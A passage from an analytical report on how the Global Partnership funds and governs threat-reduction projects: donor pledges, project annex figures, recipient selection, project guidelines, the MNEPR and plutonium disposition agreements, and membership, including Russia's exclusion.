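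### Contributions fixed by treaty

In all these arrangements each government decides for itself how much to give. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, instead agree every three years on a total for its Multilateral Fund. The richer members divide that total using the scale that sets their payments to the United Nations, which depends largely on national income. A committee of seven richer and seven developing countries approves the projects, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of them. A donor may spend up to a fifth of its share through its own agencies, but only on projects the committee has approved.

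This solves two problems the IAEA's fund has. Income is predictable for three years at a time, and donors can't earmark their money for something else and leave the committee's priorities unfunded.

The ozone fund would be hard to copy for weapons materials. Its committee can compare the cost of converting a refrigerator factory with the cost at similar factories elsewhere. A committee choosing which weapons laboratories to fund would need to know which were easiest to steal from, and few governments would share that information with a committee of fourteen countries. Recipients also hold half the votes on the ozone committee, and donors might not accept that for spending they regard as part of their own defence.

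### What donors pledged

The Global Partnership's founders left the members other than the United States to decide how much each would contribute toward their combined $10 billion. By May 2005, nearly three years after Kananaskis, their pledges still fell short of that amount. A table in a US House of Representatives record shows total pledges of $17.1 billion, or $19.1 billion including the $2 billion that Russia had promised to spend on its own territory.

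| Donor | Ten-year pledge | Yearly pledge as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 billion | 0.0096% |
| Germany | up to $1.5 billion | 0.0069% |
| Italy | $1.3 billion | not given |
| France | $971 million | not given |
| Canada | $800 million | 0.0087% |
| United Kingdom | $750 million | 0.0049% |
| Japan | just over $200 million | 0.0006% |
| Russia | $2 billion | 0.0148% |

The EU had pledged another €1 billion. All the other donors together, including Norway with €100 million and Poland with $100,000, had promised less than 2% of the total.

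Shares based on national income would have raised much more money. At the American rate, Japan would have pledged around $3 billion. If Germany, Britain and Canada had also pledged at that rate, the four countries together would have added more than $4 billion, and the total would have passed $20 billion without Russia. The American rate was not very demanding, since Washington could count spending it had already planned. Japan accounts for most of the gap in this calculation, and the founders had no agreed way to ask it for more.

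The figures in the table are pledges, and some are only upper limits. Their value in US dollars also changed with exchange rates. Canada's C$1 billion was worth about US$750 million in November 2003 and US$800 million eighteen months later, although Canada had not increased its pledge. In its 2007 review, the working group said members were in a strong position to raise the $20 billion by 2012.

### What members report

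Each year the members list their projects in an annex, and the Global Partnership publishes the totals.

| Year | Projects | Reported value | Members reporting | Average value per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 295 | $1.1 billion | 18 | $3.7 million |
| 2019 | 182 | $534 million | not given | $2.9 million |
| 2020 | 245 | $669 million | 14 | $2.7 million |
| 2021 | 181 | $477 million | 10 | $2.6 million |
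| 2022 | 282 | $2.1 billion | 17 | $7.4 million |
| 2023 | 319 | $2.0 billion | 25 | $6.3 million |
| 2024 | 424 | $1.92 billion | 18 | $4.5 million |
| 2025 | 344 | $3.13 billion | 15 | $9.1 million |

By these figures, the value of the work grew more than sixfold between 2021 and 2025. Some of that growth may be real, because protecting Ukrainian nuclear sites became a priority after the 2022 invasion. But there are several reasons not to read the table as a record of spending.

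The number of members that report changes every year, and the total depends heavily on which ones do. Eight more reported in 2023 than in 2022, yet the total fell slightly. In 2025 fewer members reported fewer projects than the year before, but the total rose by more than 60%. The average value per project doubled, which suggests a few very large entries or a change in how values were calculated, more than a general increase in activity. The Partnership's website also has two versions of the 2024 annex, one with a file name indicating that it includes Germany and the EU, so the other apparently left out these two larger donors.

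Many entries also cover several years. In the 2018 annex, Denmark listed a biosecurity programme in Kenya at $2.3 million, but this was for work from 2014 to 2019, or about $400,000 a year. For some of its longer projects, Sweden listed only the 2018 amount. The Global Partnership Working Group's summary, headed "expenditure", gives a total of $1.09 billion, but the group did not explain how it had treated the two kinds of entry. If members list a five-year project at its full value in every annex, adding up the annual totals will count it five times. This could inflate cumulative figures such as the $26 billion that Canada's summit negotiator gave for the Partnership's projects.

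Two members can also report the same money. The EU paid for a €3.5 million project on disease outbreaks in West and Central Africa, but the 2018 annex lists France as the implementing country. Another project, worth nearly €10 million, appears under Britain and Italy although an EU programme financed it. The EU was also one of the 18 members that reported that year, so if it listed either project too, the money would be counted twice. The same can happen when one member gives money to another to spend. Canada listed C$3.25 million that it gave the US State Department to help countries enforce sanctions on North Korea, while the State Department listed about $13 million for its own programme with the same purpose. It is unclear whether the American figure included the Canadian money.

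Donors also spend some of the money at home. The largest American entry among the worldwide projects was about $95 million for converting research reactors to safer fuel, of which only about $17.5 million supported partners in other countries. Converting a reactor in the United States also removes bomb material, but it does not involve one country paying for another's security.

The annex also lists a broad range of work as threat reduction. Sweden included SEK 14.2 million (about €1.4 million) for an insect research centre in Kenya whose mission is to reduce poverty and improve food supplies and health. The centre studies insects that spread disease, so the grant has some relevance to biological threats, though a development agency might well have paid for it anyway. But the total leaves out a training programme for infectious disease specialists that Japan ran from 2017 to 2022, because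 Japan gave no value for it.

The table gives a rough idea of scale. Members report projects worth between half a billion and three billion dollars a year, though actual spending in any single year could be well below that. Counts of projects and countries give some indication of how widely the money is spread. The Arms Control Association's *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (2025) gives 159 countries for the 2024 projects, and the Partnership gives 158 for 2025. Nearly half of the 2025 projects dealt with nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 with biological threats and 56 with chemical ones, according to Davenport. These counts treat a small workshop the same as a new laboratory, so they do not show where most of the money went.

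### Dependence on a few donors

In 2005 the United States accounted for 58% of all pledges apart from Russia's. Its current share is harder to establish because the Partnership's annual totals do not show how much each member contributed. The 2018 annex suggests that contributions can be very uneven even when there are many donors. Twelve of Canada's worldwide projects that year, including support for Interpol and for IAEA inspections in Iran, totalled about C$23 million. The American programme for converting reactors alone was worth more than five times as much, even if most of that money stayed in the United States.

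The IAEA's fund has more donors than it used to, but many governments do not keep giving. 48 countries have contributed since its creation, but only 25 of them did so between 2020 and 2024. Carlson and Tilemann describe the United States as a long-standing major source of the agency's voluntary funding and China as a significant newer one. The IAEA considers new donors necessary for its nuclear security work to continue.

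American budgets for 2026 and 2027 therefore matter more to this field than those of any other single donor. If the 2005 shares still held and the United States halved its contribution, every other donor would have to give about 70% more to keep the total the same. Such a cut would be slow to appear in the annexes, because a five-year project that the United States approved in 2024 could be listed at full value until 2028, even if Congress provided no money for new ones. Support for a particular institution can end much faster, as it did when the United States withdrew from the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine.

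The damage a large donor does by leaving depends on how the donors have pooled their money. Under coordinated spending, the donor's projects stop unless another government takes them over, and that government may need new contracts and a new agreement with the recipient. If the donor was managing other countries' contributions, as Britain did at Shchuch'ye, their projects are also at risk. A trust fund can continue for a while on its reserves. The reserves in the IAEA's fund would cover about two years of spending at the 2024 rate, provided the remaining donors' conditions allowed the agency to spend them on the work the departing donor had funded.

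## How recipients are chosen, and on what terms they are helped

The choice of where to spend the money depends partly on how much harm the material could do and how easily a thief could take it. It also depends on need, since some holders cannot afford better security and others have simply not bought it. The recipient has to consent, because no donor can put a fence around another country's laboratory without permission. Each donor also wants projects that matter to its own citizens.

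Choosing recipients by the danger they pose often gives a different answer from choosing them by need. A rich state with a large, poorly guarded stock of dangerous material poses a serious danger but needs little financial help. A poor state may need help badly even though its few small laboratories pose little danger to anyone abroad.

### What decided the choice in each period

In 2002 all four considerations pointed to Russia. It had vast stocks and had recently been poor, its president had agreed to let donors in, and the attacks of September 2001 had alarmed the donors. The founders therefore had little trouble choosing the country, but they differed over which work to do there.

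Russia got much of what it wanted. In its 2007 review, the Global Partnership Working Group reported significant progress on Russia's top two priorities, destroying chemical weapons and dismantling submarines. Members had also helped to guard fissile material, but the group listed disposing of it, along with biosecurity, among the areas they had not fully addressed. A ranking based on what terrorists could do with the material would have put plutonium well ahead of old submarines. But submarines were more practical for small donors, who could pay to dismantle one boat and see the job finished, whereas a partly built plutonium plant is useless.

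The formal test for other former Soviet states was whether they would accept the G8's conditions. In 2002 the G8 leaders offered to negotiate with any country that would adopt their guidelines for projects, and Ukraine had joined as a recipient by 2007. An applicant had to confirm formally that it would meet the conditions and describe in detail the projects it wanted, but it did not have to show that its materials were more dangerous than those of other countries.

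After 2011 the members worked worldwide, and their own priorities became more explicit. Under the Global Partnership's *Principles & Guidelines*, members still help states that lack the resources to secure their materials. But in 2025 members added to the guidelines that project decisions are subject to "GP member country priorities". American funding calls are more specific. The US State Department has invited bids for work to stop hostile states and terrorist groups from using such weapons "against the United States and our allies". A project that mainly protects the recipient's neighbours would be harder to justify on those terms.

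A common priority might have limited this freedom, but the members no longer have one as clear as Russia was in 2002. According to the Global Partnership's summary, Chatham House's evaluation found, among other weaknesses, that members lacked a shared view of a dominant problem.

### From request to project

Matchmaking is the process of pairing a request for help with a donor that can supply money or expertise. In outline, it works like this:

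1. Somebody identifies a problem. Members may find it through the threat assessments they share, or a government may ask for help, sometimes through the UN's 1540 Committee. Charities and other possible implementers can also propose projects.
2. Experts from the member governments discuss priorities in four sub-working groups. In November 2025 the group that deals with threats common to all CBRN materials agreed a set of "deliverables" to guide what members fund. According to the Global Partnership's *CBRN Security*, its work covers export controls, disinformation and new technologies.
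3. Members read the proposal on a secure website that is closed to everyone else.
4. A donor that likes the proposal puts it through its own approval process, such as Britain's yearly bidding round. If no donor wants it, it goes no further.
5. The donor signs a contract with an implementer, makes sure it has any agreement it needs with the recipient government, and the work begins.

In the Global Partnership's *Matchmaking*, officials invite ideas from members, partner organisations and outside implementers. This probably helps countries where an experienced implementer already works, because the implementer knows how to write a proposal that donors will fund. An understaffed ministry is less likely to produce one, even if it runs the worst-guarded laboratory in the region. The members' threat assessments could correct for this, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do because they cannot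 see the proposals that donors rejected.

### Syria, Ukraine and Africa

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, then negotiated a deal with Washington under which Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Western donors wanted to remove the chemicals from Assad's control and keep them from the armed groups fighting him, although they had no wish to help him. Building a destruction plant during the civil war would have been unsafe, so ships carried the chemicals away, and a specially equipped American vessel neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea.

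Assad's government consented under threat, and the danger outweighed the donors' dislike of it. Because the chemicals were removed, donors did not have to trust Assad to guard them afterwards. But a government that consents under threat may not declare everything, and donors can't pay to destroy a stock that the government denies having. The OPCW was never able to confirm that Assad's declaration was complete.

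After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government asked for help with the chemical weapons he left behind. The Global Partnership's members named the "identification and eventual destruction" of these weapons as one of their urgent priorities in 2025. The danger may have grown when the old government's guards left their posts, but the larger change is that inspectors can now ask Syrian officials where to look and have some hope of an honest answer.

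Consent has not been a problem in Ukraine since Russia's invasion in 2022, and donors have strong reasons of their own to help, but the main danger comes from an invading army. The Arms Control Association described projects in 2024 to strengthen security at nuclear facilities, rebuild infrastructure around Chernobyl and prepare Ukrainians to respond to attacks with CBRN weapons. Davenport reported that in 2025 members also paid to train police to counter nuclear smuggling and to reduce the threat from Russia's use of toxic chemicals.

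Members worry most about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear site, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. Donors cannot send contractors to repair or protect the site, and they depend on the few IAEA staff Russia allows in. Their own projects are in areas that Kyiv controls. Even there, better fences and locks would do little against missiles, so much of the money pays for repairs, detection and emergency response.

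The Partnership's Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA) deals with pathogens in laboratories across the continent. No single site accounts for much of the danger, and Africa has no equivalent of Zaporizhzhia or Assad's arsenal. Kebede and James argue for the initiative on the basis of need in *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*. In 2018, African countries scored an average of 32% for biosafety and biosecurity in evaluations under the World Health Organization (WHO). A 2019 index found that 81% of African Union members had no biosecurity policy.

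These figures show that help was scarce, but they don't measure how likely anyone was to steal a pathogen or how much harm a stolen one could do. A country with no policy may have few dangerous samples. But when the danger is spread thinly across many sites, a donor has no obvious worst site to start with, so it is reasonable to raise standards in many places at once. The Global Partnership also argues that the threats are too many and too varied for any one country to handle alone.

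Members consulted African officials before choosing the work. In November 2020 they held a conference with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, and then set up four groups to plan projects, each with one chair from the Partnership and one from Africa. The resulting work serves both the donors, who want safer laboratories, and African governments, who want better protection against the continent's more than 130 outbreaks a year.

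It also makes the work hard to distinguish from ordinary health aid. In May 2026, for example, Germany's public health institute installed a powerful computer in a laboratory in Rabat, Morocco, and taught eight scientists there to analyse the genomes of influenza and COVID-19 viruses. The Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences* (2026) lists this under a SIMBA programme that Canada and Britain fund in seven countries. Military and security officials first joined that programme's discussions of disease surveillance in April 2026, three years after the programme began.

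Donors' existing ties influence who gets help. According to the Global Partnership, Portugal, with Canada and Britain, runs a SIMBA project for Portuguese-speaking countries that involves a Portuguese army laboratory. This choice is sensible because Portugal can send trainers who speak the language, although language is unrelated to which pathogens a country holds.

African governments' consent is also less secure than the shared planning suggests. The Partnership's study of disinformation reviewed more than 200 sources in eight African countries and found repeated Russian claims that the West runs secret biological laboratories there. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa were the main targets. The unit that produced the study exists to counter such claims, so it is not neutral about how much they matter. Still, if voters believe the claims, their government could find it politically risky to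 let foreign specialists into a laboratory.

### Whether money follows risk or access

Donors' spending in a country depends on more than the risk from its dangerous material. Russia is the clearest example. It still has large stocks of weapons-grade plutonium, but the US Energy Department requested no money for 2015 to 2018 to help Russia dispose of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plant and Plutonium Disposition*. Loss of access is one explanation, but Russia could also pay for the work itself by then, and Congress had little wish to help it. In Syria, by contrast, members could do more about Assad's hidden weapons once he had gone, although the weapons had been there for years.

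So donors seem to choose mainly among countries that will accept their help, and within that group they weigh both the danger and their own interests. Danger can also make donors push harder for access, as when the G8 bargained with Putin in 2002 and when Washington threatened Assad in 2013.

If thieves look for the weakest site, and the weakest sites are in countries that refuse donors' help, improving security elsewhere will reduce the overall danger much less than one would expect from the number of projects.

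### The nine guidelines for projects

After a donor and a recipient are matched, they still have to agree on terms. The G8 leaders adopted nine guidelines for this in 2002, and the members revised them in 2025. Each guideline addresses a problem that can arise when one government pays for sensitive work in another's territory.

| Guideline | Problem it addresses | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, audit and donor access to sites | The donor may be unable to tell whether the work took place or where the money went | The measures no longer have to be "mutually agreed" |
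| Safety and care for the environment | A careless project could release the material it was meant to secure | Projects must also reflect members' priorities |
| Milestones, with the option to suspend or end the project | A stalled project could go on using up money | None |
| Peaceful use only, with no transfer to others | The recipient could use the equipment for weapons or sell it | Exceptions must be in writing, and protection now includes cyber security |
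| Exemption from taxes and duties | The recipient's treasury could take part of the grant | The duty now falls on governments that host projects |
| Fair procurement | Officials could give contracts to their friends | Anti-corruption standards, competition and objective criteria |
| Protection from liability | An accident could cost a donor far more than its grant | None |
| Privileges and immunities for donors' officials | Local authorities could detain or prosecute visiting staff | None |
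| Protection of sensitive information | Visitors could learn state secrets or details useful to a thief | Research is now covered too |

Suspension is the donor's main sanction. It works best when the recipient wants the rest of the project and the donor can accept leaving it unfinished. If a donor stops work on a half-built fence, the recipient is upset and the site is still unprotected, so the threat to suspend is more convincing when the work is divided into stages that are each useful on their own.

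Two of the guidelines conflict because auditors want to see the site and its records, while a security service wants to keep foreigners away from both. Each side's case is stronger when the material is more sensitive. Negotiators can limit the conflict by specifying which rooms a visitor may enter and which documents an auditor may read, but they have to do so site by site.

The guidelines are not legally binding on their own. In 2025 the members replaced "agreed" with "decided" in several places, a change diplomats often make in documents they do not intend as treaties. To give the terms legal force, a donor has to include them in an agreement with the recipient. This was slow in Russia, even though Putin had promised at Kananaskis to grant tax exemptions, liability protection and access to sites, as Butler reported.

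### How liability and access delayed the clean-up in northern Russia

In May 2003, naval bases in north-west Russia stored 248 submarine reactor cores containing about 99 tonnes of uranium. Norway and other nearby countries wanted to pay for a clean-up. In March 1999, they and Russia had declared themselves ready to negotiate a common legal agreement, so that each donor would not need its own. Negotiating this agreement, the Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation (MNEPR), took more than four years.

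Tax was one of the main obstacles to signing the agreement. Donors feared Russia would tax the money and equipment they gave, and they wanted Russian subcontractors to be exempt as well as foreign suppliers. Digges (2003) reported for Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, that Russian officials had claimed their country's laws made it impossible to sign. The parties finally signed in Stockholm on 21 May 2003 and agreed to apply the terms provisionally until Russia's parliament ratified them. The signing cleared the way for an initial €62 million from a European fund.

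The treaty text, in OECD NEA's *Framework Agreement on a Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation* (2020), turns several of the guidelines into duties:

- Russia had to get letters from local authorities confirming that they would not tax the aid. If anyone did tax it, a donor could suspend or cancel the project.
- A donor could ask to see how the recipient was using its aid, and had a right to do so within sixty days. It could audit the records for seven years after the project ended.
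- Russia had to give access to the sites where work required it. If Russian law restricted entry, the two sides had to work out a procedure in the contract for that project.

The rule on access gave donors a right to enter, but they still had to negotiate the hardest question, which was what that right meant at a secret naval base. Bellona had said that access was a crucial sticking point in the American programmes too, because the Russian military kept foreigners out of some sites.

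Liability was so contentious that the negotiators put it in a separate protocol. Suppose a British contractor drops a container of spent fuel while loading it onto a ship, and radioactive material contaminates the harbour and Norwegian fishing grounds. Under the protocol, Russia cannot sue the contractor for the damage to the harbour. If Norwegian fishermen sue, Russia has to pay for the contractor's defence and any compensation. The protocol does not protect individuals who caused the damage on purpose, and Russia can still sue to enforce the express terms of a contract.

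A good argument for putting this burden on Russia is that it owned the fuel and would have faced the same danger without help. Few companies would handle spent fuel for a modest fee if one accident could bankrupt them. But the arrangement creates a moral hazard on the donors' side, since a contractor that does not pay for accidents has less reason to avoid them.

The United States changed its mind at the last minute and signed the main agreement, but refused to sign the protocol. Its own agreement with Russia, for the Nunn-Lugar programme, put nearly all liability on the Russian side, and American officials wanted terms at least as strict in every other agreement. Russia preferred to use the new protocol as the model for other agreements.

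That quarrel soon stopped other work. Digges (2003) reported that a 1998 agreement on plutonium research lapsed in July 2003 because the two governments could not settle its liability terms. The State Department allowed a three-month extension but reviewed new projects case by case. The US Energy Department had also announced that it would let an agreement on civilian jobs for weapons scientists expire that September unless Russia accepted similar changes on liability. A spokesman for the US agency that ran the plutonium work said his colleagues simply wanted to continue it.

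Neither programme posed much risk of a costly accident. The plutonium agreement covered research and small pilot projects rather than construction, and the other programme retrained scientists. The State Department was probably more worried that Russia could cite any concession in later talks about riskier work. If so, concern about future projects delayed programmes that were meant to reduce an existing danger.

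MNEPR came into force on 14 April 2004 for Russia, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Other countries ratified it later, the United States only in May 2013, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Framework agreement on a Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation*. By then the United States' own agreement with Russia was about to expire. Germany and other donors paid for several projects in the north, including a store at Saida Bay for the reactor compartments of scrapped submarines. Radio Canada International's *Russia to scrap multilateral nuclear environmental agreement* credits MNEPR's terms on liability, access and tax with making such aid possible.

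In December 2024, Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from MNEPR, according to www1.ru's *Russia Withdraws from Joint Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Program* (2024). Most cooperation had already stopped. TASS's *Russia withdraws from agreement on multilateral nuclear environmental program* reports that the Russian foreign ministry dated the suspension to between 2015 and 2017. Withdrawal requires ninety days' written notice, and the Dutch database records no Russian exit, so it is unclear when the withdrawal took effect. Under the treaty's terms, the rules on audits, taxes and the use of equipment still bind a country that leaves, as does the liability protocol, but a donor would have little chance of enforcing them in Russia today.

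### How the plan to pay for plutonium disposal failed

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, together enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons. They signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in Moscow on 29 August and in Washington on 1 September. Russia planned to mix all of its 34 tonnes with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn it in power reactors. The spent fuel would be so radioactive that recovering the plutonium would be very difficult.

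Russia needed a factory to make the fuel, and the whole Russian programme would cost an estimated $1.7 billion. The United States offered up to $400 million and Britain just over $100 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *G-8 Addresses Russian Plutonium Disposition* (2000). Russia had promised nothing, so more than two-thirds of the cost was uncovered. An American official had said that the programme would not go forward without substantial international financing.

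By 2003 the estimate had risen to between $2.1 billion and $2.7 billion, and the G8 summit that June had failed to raise enough. A European official told Digges that Russia would soon have to choose between waiting until it had all the money and starting to build with what it had, at the risk of never finishing. Separate national pledges had worked at Shchuch'ye because the United States had taken on most of the main plant, but no government was willing to do the same for the plutonium factory.

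Liability also held up the work. The negotiators had postponed the question in 2000 and did not sign a protocol on it until September 2006. The delays affected the American programme too, because the two countries had promised to proceed in parallel and Congress had tied construction of the American factory to progress on the Russian one.

Russian officials eventually lost interest in MOX for ordinary reactors and wanted to use the plutonium in fast reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they burn under some conditions, as the Sun Journal reported. In a joint statement in 2007, Russia agreed to pay for most of the work itself. Sam Nunn welcomed this change in *Statement of Former Senator Sam Nunn*. A protocol of April 2010 then allowed Russia to use the fast reactors. The financing problem shrank considerably, mainly because donors were now contributing to something Russia wanted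 to do anyway. Any further American money would therefore have had little additional effect.

The United States then struggled to carry out its half of the plutonium agreement. In 2002 its officials had estimated that designing and building the American MOX factory would cost about $1 billion, but the construction estimate later rose to $7.78 billion. The Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium with an inert material and bury it instead. *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016) explains that the agreement allowed a change of method only if both sides accepted it. Russia objected that someone could dig up the diluted plutonium and use it in weapons. American officials replied that this would be far too difficult and expensive.

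On 3 October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement. His conditions for resuming it included an end to American sanctions, compensation for the damage they had caused, and fewer American troops in eastern Europe. The dispute over plutonium gave him a legal complaint, but most of these demands were unrelated to it.

Russia has now left the agreement altogether. The two houses of parliament approved the law on 8 and 22 October 2025, and Putin signed it on 27 October, according to the translation in *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

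It is less clear whether the agreement was ever in force. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* dates its entry into force to July 2011. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) disputes this, arguing that Moscow never officially published its 2011 ratification law, so the law never took effect. But a state usually cannot escape a treaty by pointing to a mistake in its own procedures. The dispute makes no difference for the future, since Russia no longer accepts the agreement.

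Russia still seems bound by one promise, not to use this plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose. Putin ordered this in his 2016 decree, and the 2025 law did not cancel the order. He could revoke it with another decree, and without the international inspections planned in 2010, outsiders cannot check whether Russia is complying. Neither country needs the material for new weapons, because each has more weapons-grade plutonium than it can use. This lack of need is a better reason than the decree's legal status to expect Russia to keep the promise, but it does not protect the plutonium from theft.

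## How members join, and how they leave

Russia needed votes in both houses of parliament and its president's signature to leave the plutonium agreement. A government could leave the Global Partnership just by no longer attending its meetings, because the Partnership has no treaty, secretariat or dues. Joining is also fairly easy, which helps to explain how the Partnership reached 31 members and why about half of them reported no projects for 2025.

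### What a member accepts, and what it gets

Jenkins, who chaired the group for the United States in 2012, said in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *Global Partnership Revamped in 2012* that a new member first had to accept the Partnership's principles but did not have to promise money.

The Global Partnership had six principles at the time and now has seven. Members commit to support the treaties against weapons of mass destruction, account for and guard their own CBRN materials, police their borders, control sensitive exports and dispose of stocks they don't need. The seventh principle covers emerging threats, including those from new technologies and disinformation. Four of the seven also commit members to help states that lack the means to do the same, but none specifies an amount. A country could do much of what the principles require without spending anything abroad.

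In return, members can use the secure website and attend the meetings. The main benefit is knowing what other governments plan. Alan Heyes, who used to manage British threat reduction projects, interviewed about 30 officials for the Arms Control Association after the Partnership's first decade. A few told him that the Partnership had not influenced their country's work, but hearing about other members' plans had helped them avoid paying for the same thing twice.

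Members decide by consensus, so any of them can hold up a joint statement or a list of priorities. But no member can veto another's spending. As one senior official told Heyes, strictly speaking there are no Partnership projects, only national and international ones that members declare to the group.

The members are not equal. The chair sets the year's priorities and appoints the leaders of the sub-working groups. Only G7 countries take the chair, so 24 of the 31 members never hold it. The gap was wider until 2012, because members outside the G8 were typically invited to only two of the four meetings each year.

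### From 8 members to 31

The G8 leaders invited other countries to join from the start, provided they adopted the principles and the guidelines for projects.

| Date | Members | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | The G8 countries | The leaders launch the Partnership |
| June 2003 | Five more | Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland decide to join |
| December 2012 | 25 | Mexico joins |
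| June 2013 | 26 | The Philippines joins |
| March 2014 | One fewer | The G7 countries exclude Russia |
| February 2025 | 31 | Canada gives this total as it begins its year in the chair |
| March 2026 | 31 | The total has not changed under France |

The first five newcomers were all European (United States Embassy, 2003), and several were close enough to Russia to worry about its submarines and reactors. But at their 2008 summit in Hokkaido, the G8 leaders accepted that the Partnership should work wherever the risks were greatest, and by 2012 its members wanted to recruit countries from the regions where they planned to work.

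That year, a subgroup on membership listed 18 countries to approach. According to Jenkins, it looked for regional leaders and countries with relevant expertise. The process could be informal. Mexican officials observed a meeting in Stockholm in August 2012, becoming the Partnership's first Latin American participants, and by December Mexico was a full member. When the Philippines followed, the U.S. Department of State welcomed the expansion of Southeast Asian representation (*The Philippines Joins G8 Global Partnership as 26th Member*, 2013).

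Growth then slowed. Allowing for Russia's departure, only five or six members joined between June 2013 and February 2025, depending on whether the earlier total included the European Union. Even if every new member since 2012 was on the subgroup's list of 18 targets, fewer than half of those targets joined. One reason may be that, as officials told Heyes, they expected it to be hard to persuade countries with urgent social and economic problems to spend their limited money on global security. Some also struggled to explain what membership added for a country already in the IAEA and similar bodies.

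The most recent version of the test is in the Global Partnership's *A Message from Canada as Incoming GP President for 2025* (2025), which says Canada wanted to engage countries and organisations that had shown "a capacity and willingness to contribute meaningfully" to threat reduction. Canada was describing whom it would approach, and it set no minimum contribution, although the wording sounds stricter than the 2012 criteria. Since members work by consensus, the practical test is presumably whether any existing member objects.

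### Recipients that became members, and partners that cannot

Countries can receive help without joining, and most recipients have never joined, but several that began as recipients have since become members. The Global Partnership's *Our Partners* lists Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Georgia among the members, along with Jordan, Chile and the Philippines.

Membership lets Ukrainian officials explain their country's needs directly to the governments that might pay, and help write the priorities those governments consult. Ukraine can also contribute funding, and Heyes counted it among the 22 countries that had done so by early 2013.

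Giving recipients a say could create a conflict of interest in a body with a common account, because they would be voting on grants to themselves. Donors in the Partnership face little risk of this because each controls its own money. That may be why they admitted recipients without balancing votes between donors and recipients, as the ozone fund's committee does.

Partner organisations have a more limited role. Jenkins began inviting international organisations to meetings in 2012, partly to keep members from duplicating their work. Companies, charities and other implementers also attend. CRDF Global, an American non-profit that carries out security projects for governments, sent two people to the working group's meeting in Vancouver in November 2025. They took part in three of the four sub-working groups and reported on work they had done with Canada's foreign ministry (CRDF Global, 2025).

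Implementers know which sites have broken alarms and which ministries answer letters, so donors have good reason to listen to them. But an organisation that depends on project funding has an incentive to recommend more projects of the kind it runs. Members can guard against this by making the final choice themselves, as long as they know enough to question the implementers' recommendations.

### Many members, fewer active ones

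Fifteen of the 31 members reported projects for 2025. Some of the other 16 were probably active too. Twenty-five members had reported for 2023, so at least ten of them did not report for 2025, and they are unlikely to have all stopped work. A small ministry may have missed the deadline. Others may have offered something that doesn't appear in a list of projects, such as trainers or advice on their region.

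Starting a programme also takes time. Heyes noted that some early members needed three or four years to set up their projects in Russia, even though they had a clear list of tasks and only one country to deal with. But real inactivity is also part of the explanation. In its evaluation, Chatham House found that some members paid little attention to the Partnership and warned about "passive membership".

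An inactive member does the others little harm, since it may slow down a consensus but takes no money from anyone. It can even help if it makes the Partnership look less like a Western club, an image Chatham House identified as one of the problems. The greater danger is that other governments mistake the number of members for the number of donors. If a large donor leaves, 30 members remain, but perhaps only 14 of them have recent projects.

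The members could require every country to pledge money, but one of the officials Heyes interviewed thought this would put off the countries they most wanted to attract. A milder rule would require each member to report every year, even if it had nothing to list. Outsiders could then tell whether a member had done nothing or had forgotten to report.

### Russia's exclusion

In December 2013, at the end of Britain's year as chair, the Foreign & Commonwealth Office report *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013) called the members "like-minded states". Russia was still a member and was about to take over as chair, along with the G8 presidency, for 2014.

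Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On 24 March the leaders of the other seven G8 countries met in The Hague and suspended their participation in the group. They skipped the planned Sochi summit and met in Brussels in June without Russia. Russia lost its place in the Partnership as a result. The Partnership had no procedure for expelling members, and because it works by consensus, it could hardly have expelled a country that objected. The G7 leaders avoided this problem by acting in the parent group, the G8.

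Russia's exclusion did not by itself end any projects there, because they rested on agreements between governments rather than on membership. Many projects were already finished or nearly finished. According to Heyes, contractors had dismantled all 192 of the retired submarines on the Partnership's list, and most members regarded their work in the former Soviet Union as almost complete. Britain had already ended its main programme there, but Norway and Sweden intended to continue.

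The more serious loss was in guarding nuclear material. In December 2014, Russian officials told their American counterparts that Russia would no longer accept help with most security work at its nuclear sites. Russia might have made this choice even if it had kept its seat, because the quarrel over Ukraine had soured relations generally and it could now afford its own guards. The northern clean-up under MNEPR also largely stopped in the following years. When the projects ended, donors lost access to the sites, so they can no longer check for themselves whether the fences and alarms they paid for still work.

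Members have since begun to fund work to counter threats from Russia. The Canadian presidency of the Global Partnership reported in its outgoing message for 2025 that members were determined to help Ukraine "combat Russian WMD attacks and provocations".

### China and the Nigerian uranium

Four years after the exclusion, Russian and American experts were nevertheless working together at a research reactor in northern Nigeria, along with experts from China, which has never been a member.

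The reactor, at Ahmadu Bello University, was a small model that the China National Nuclear Corporation designed and sold abroad. It started up in 2004 and was used for experiments and teaching. Its fuel contained just over a kilogram of Chinese uranium enriched to more than 90%, which is weapons-grade. Davenport pointed out in *Nigeria Ships HEU to China* that this is far too little for a warhead, but the worry was that terrorist groups active in Nigeria might steal it, perhaps to combine with material from elsewhere.

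Britain and other Partnership members paid for parts of the work, but they could not have done it without China:

1. In 2016 Nigeria's atomic energy commission started a project to convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel. The IAEA names China, Norway and Britain among the countries that supported it.
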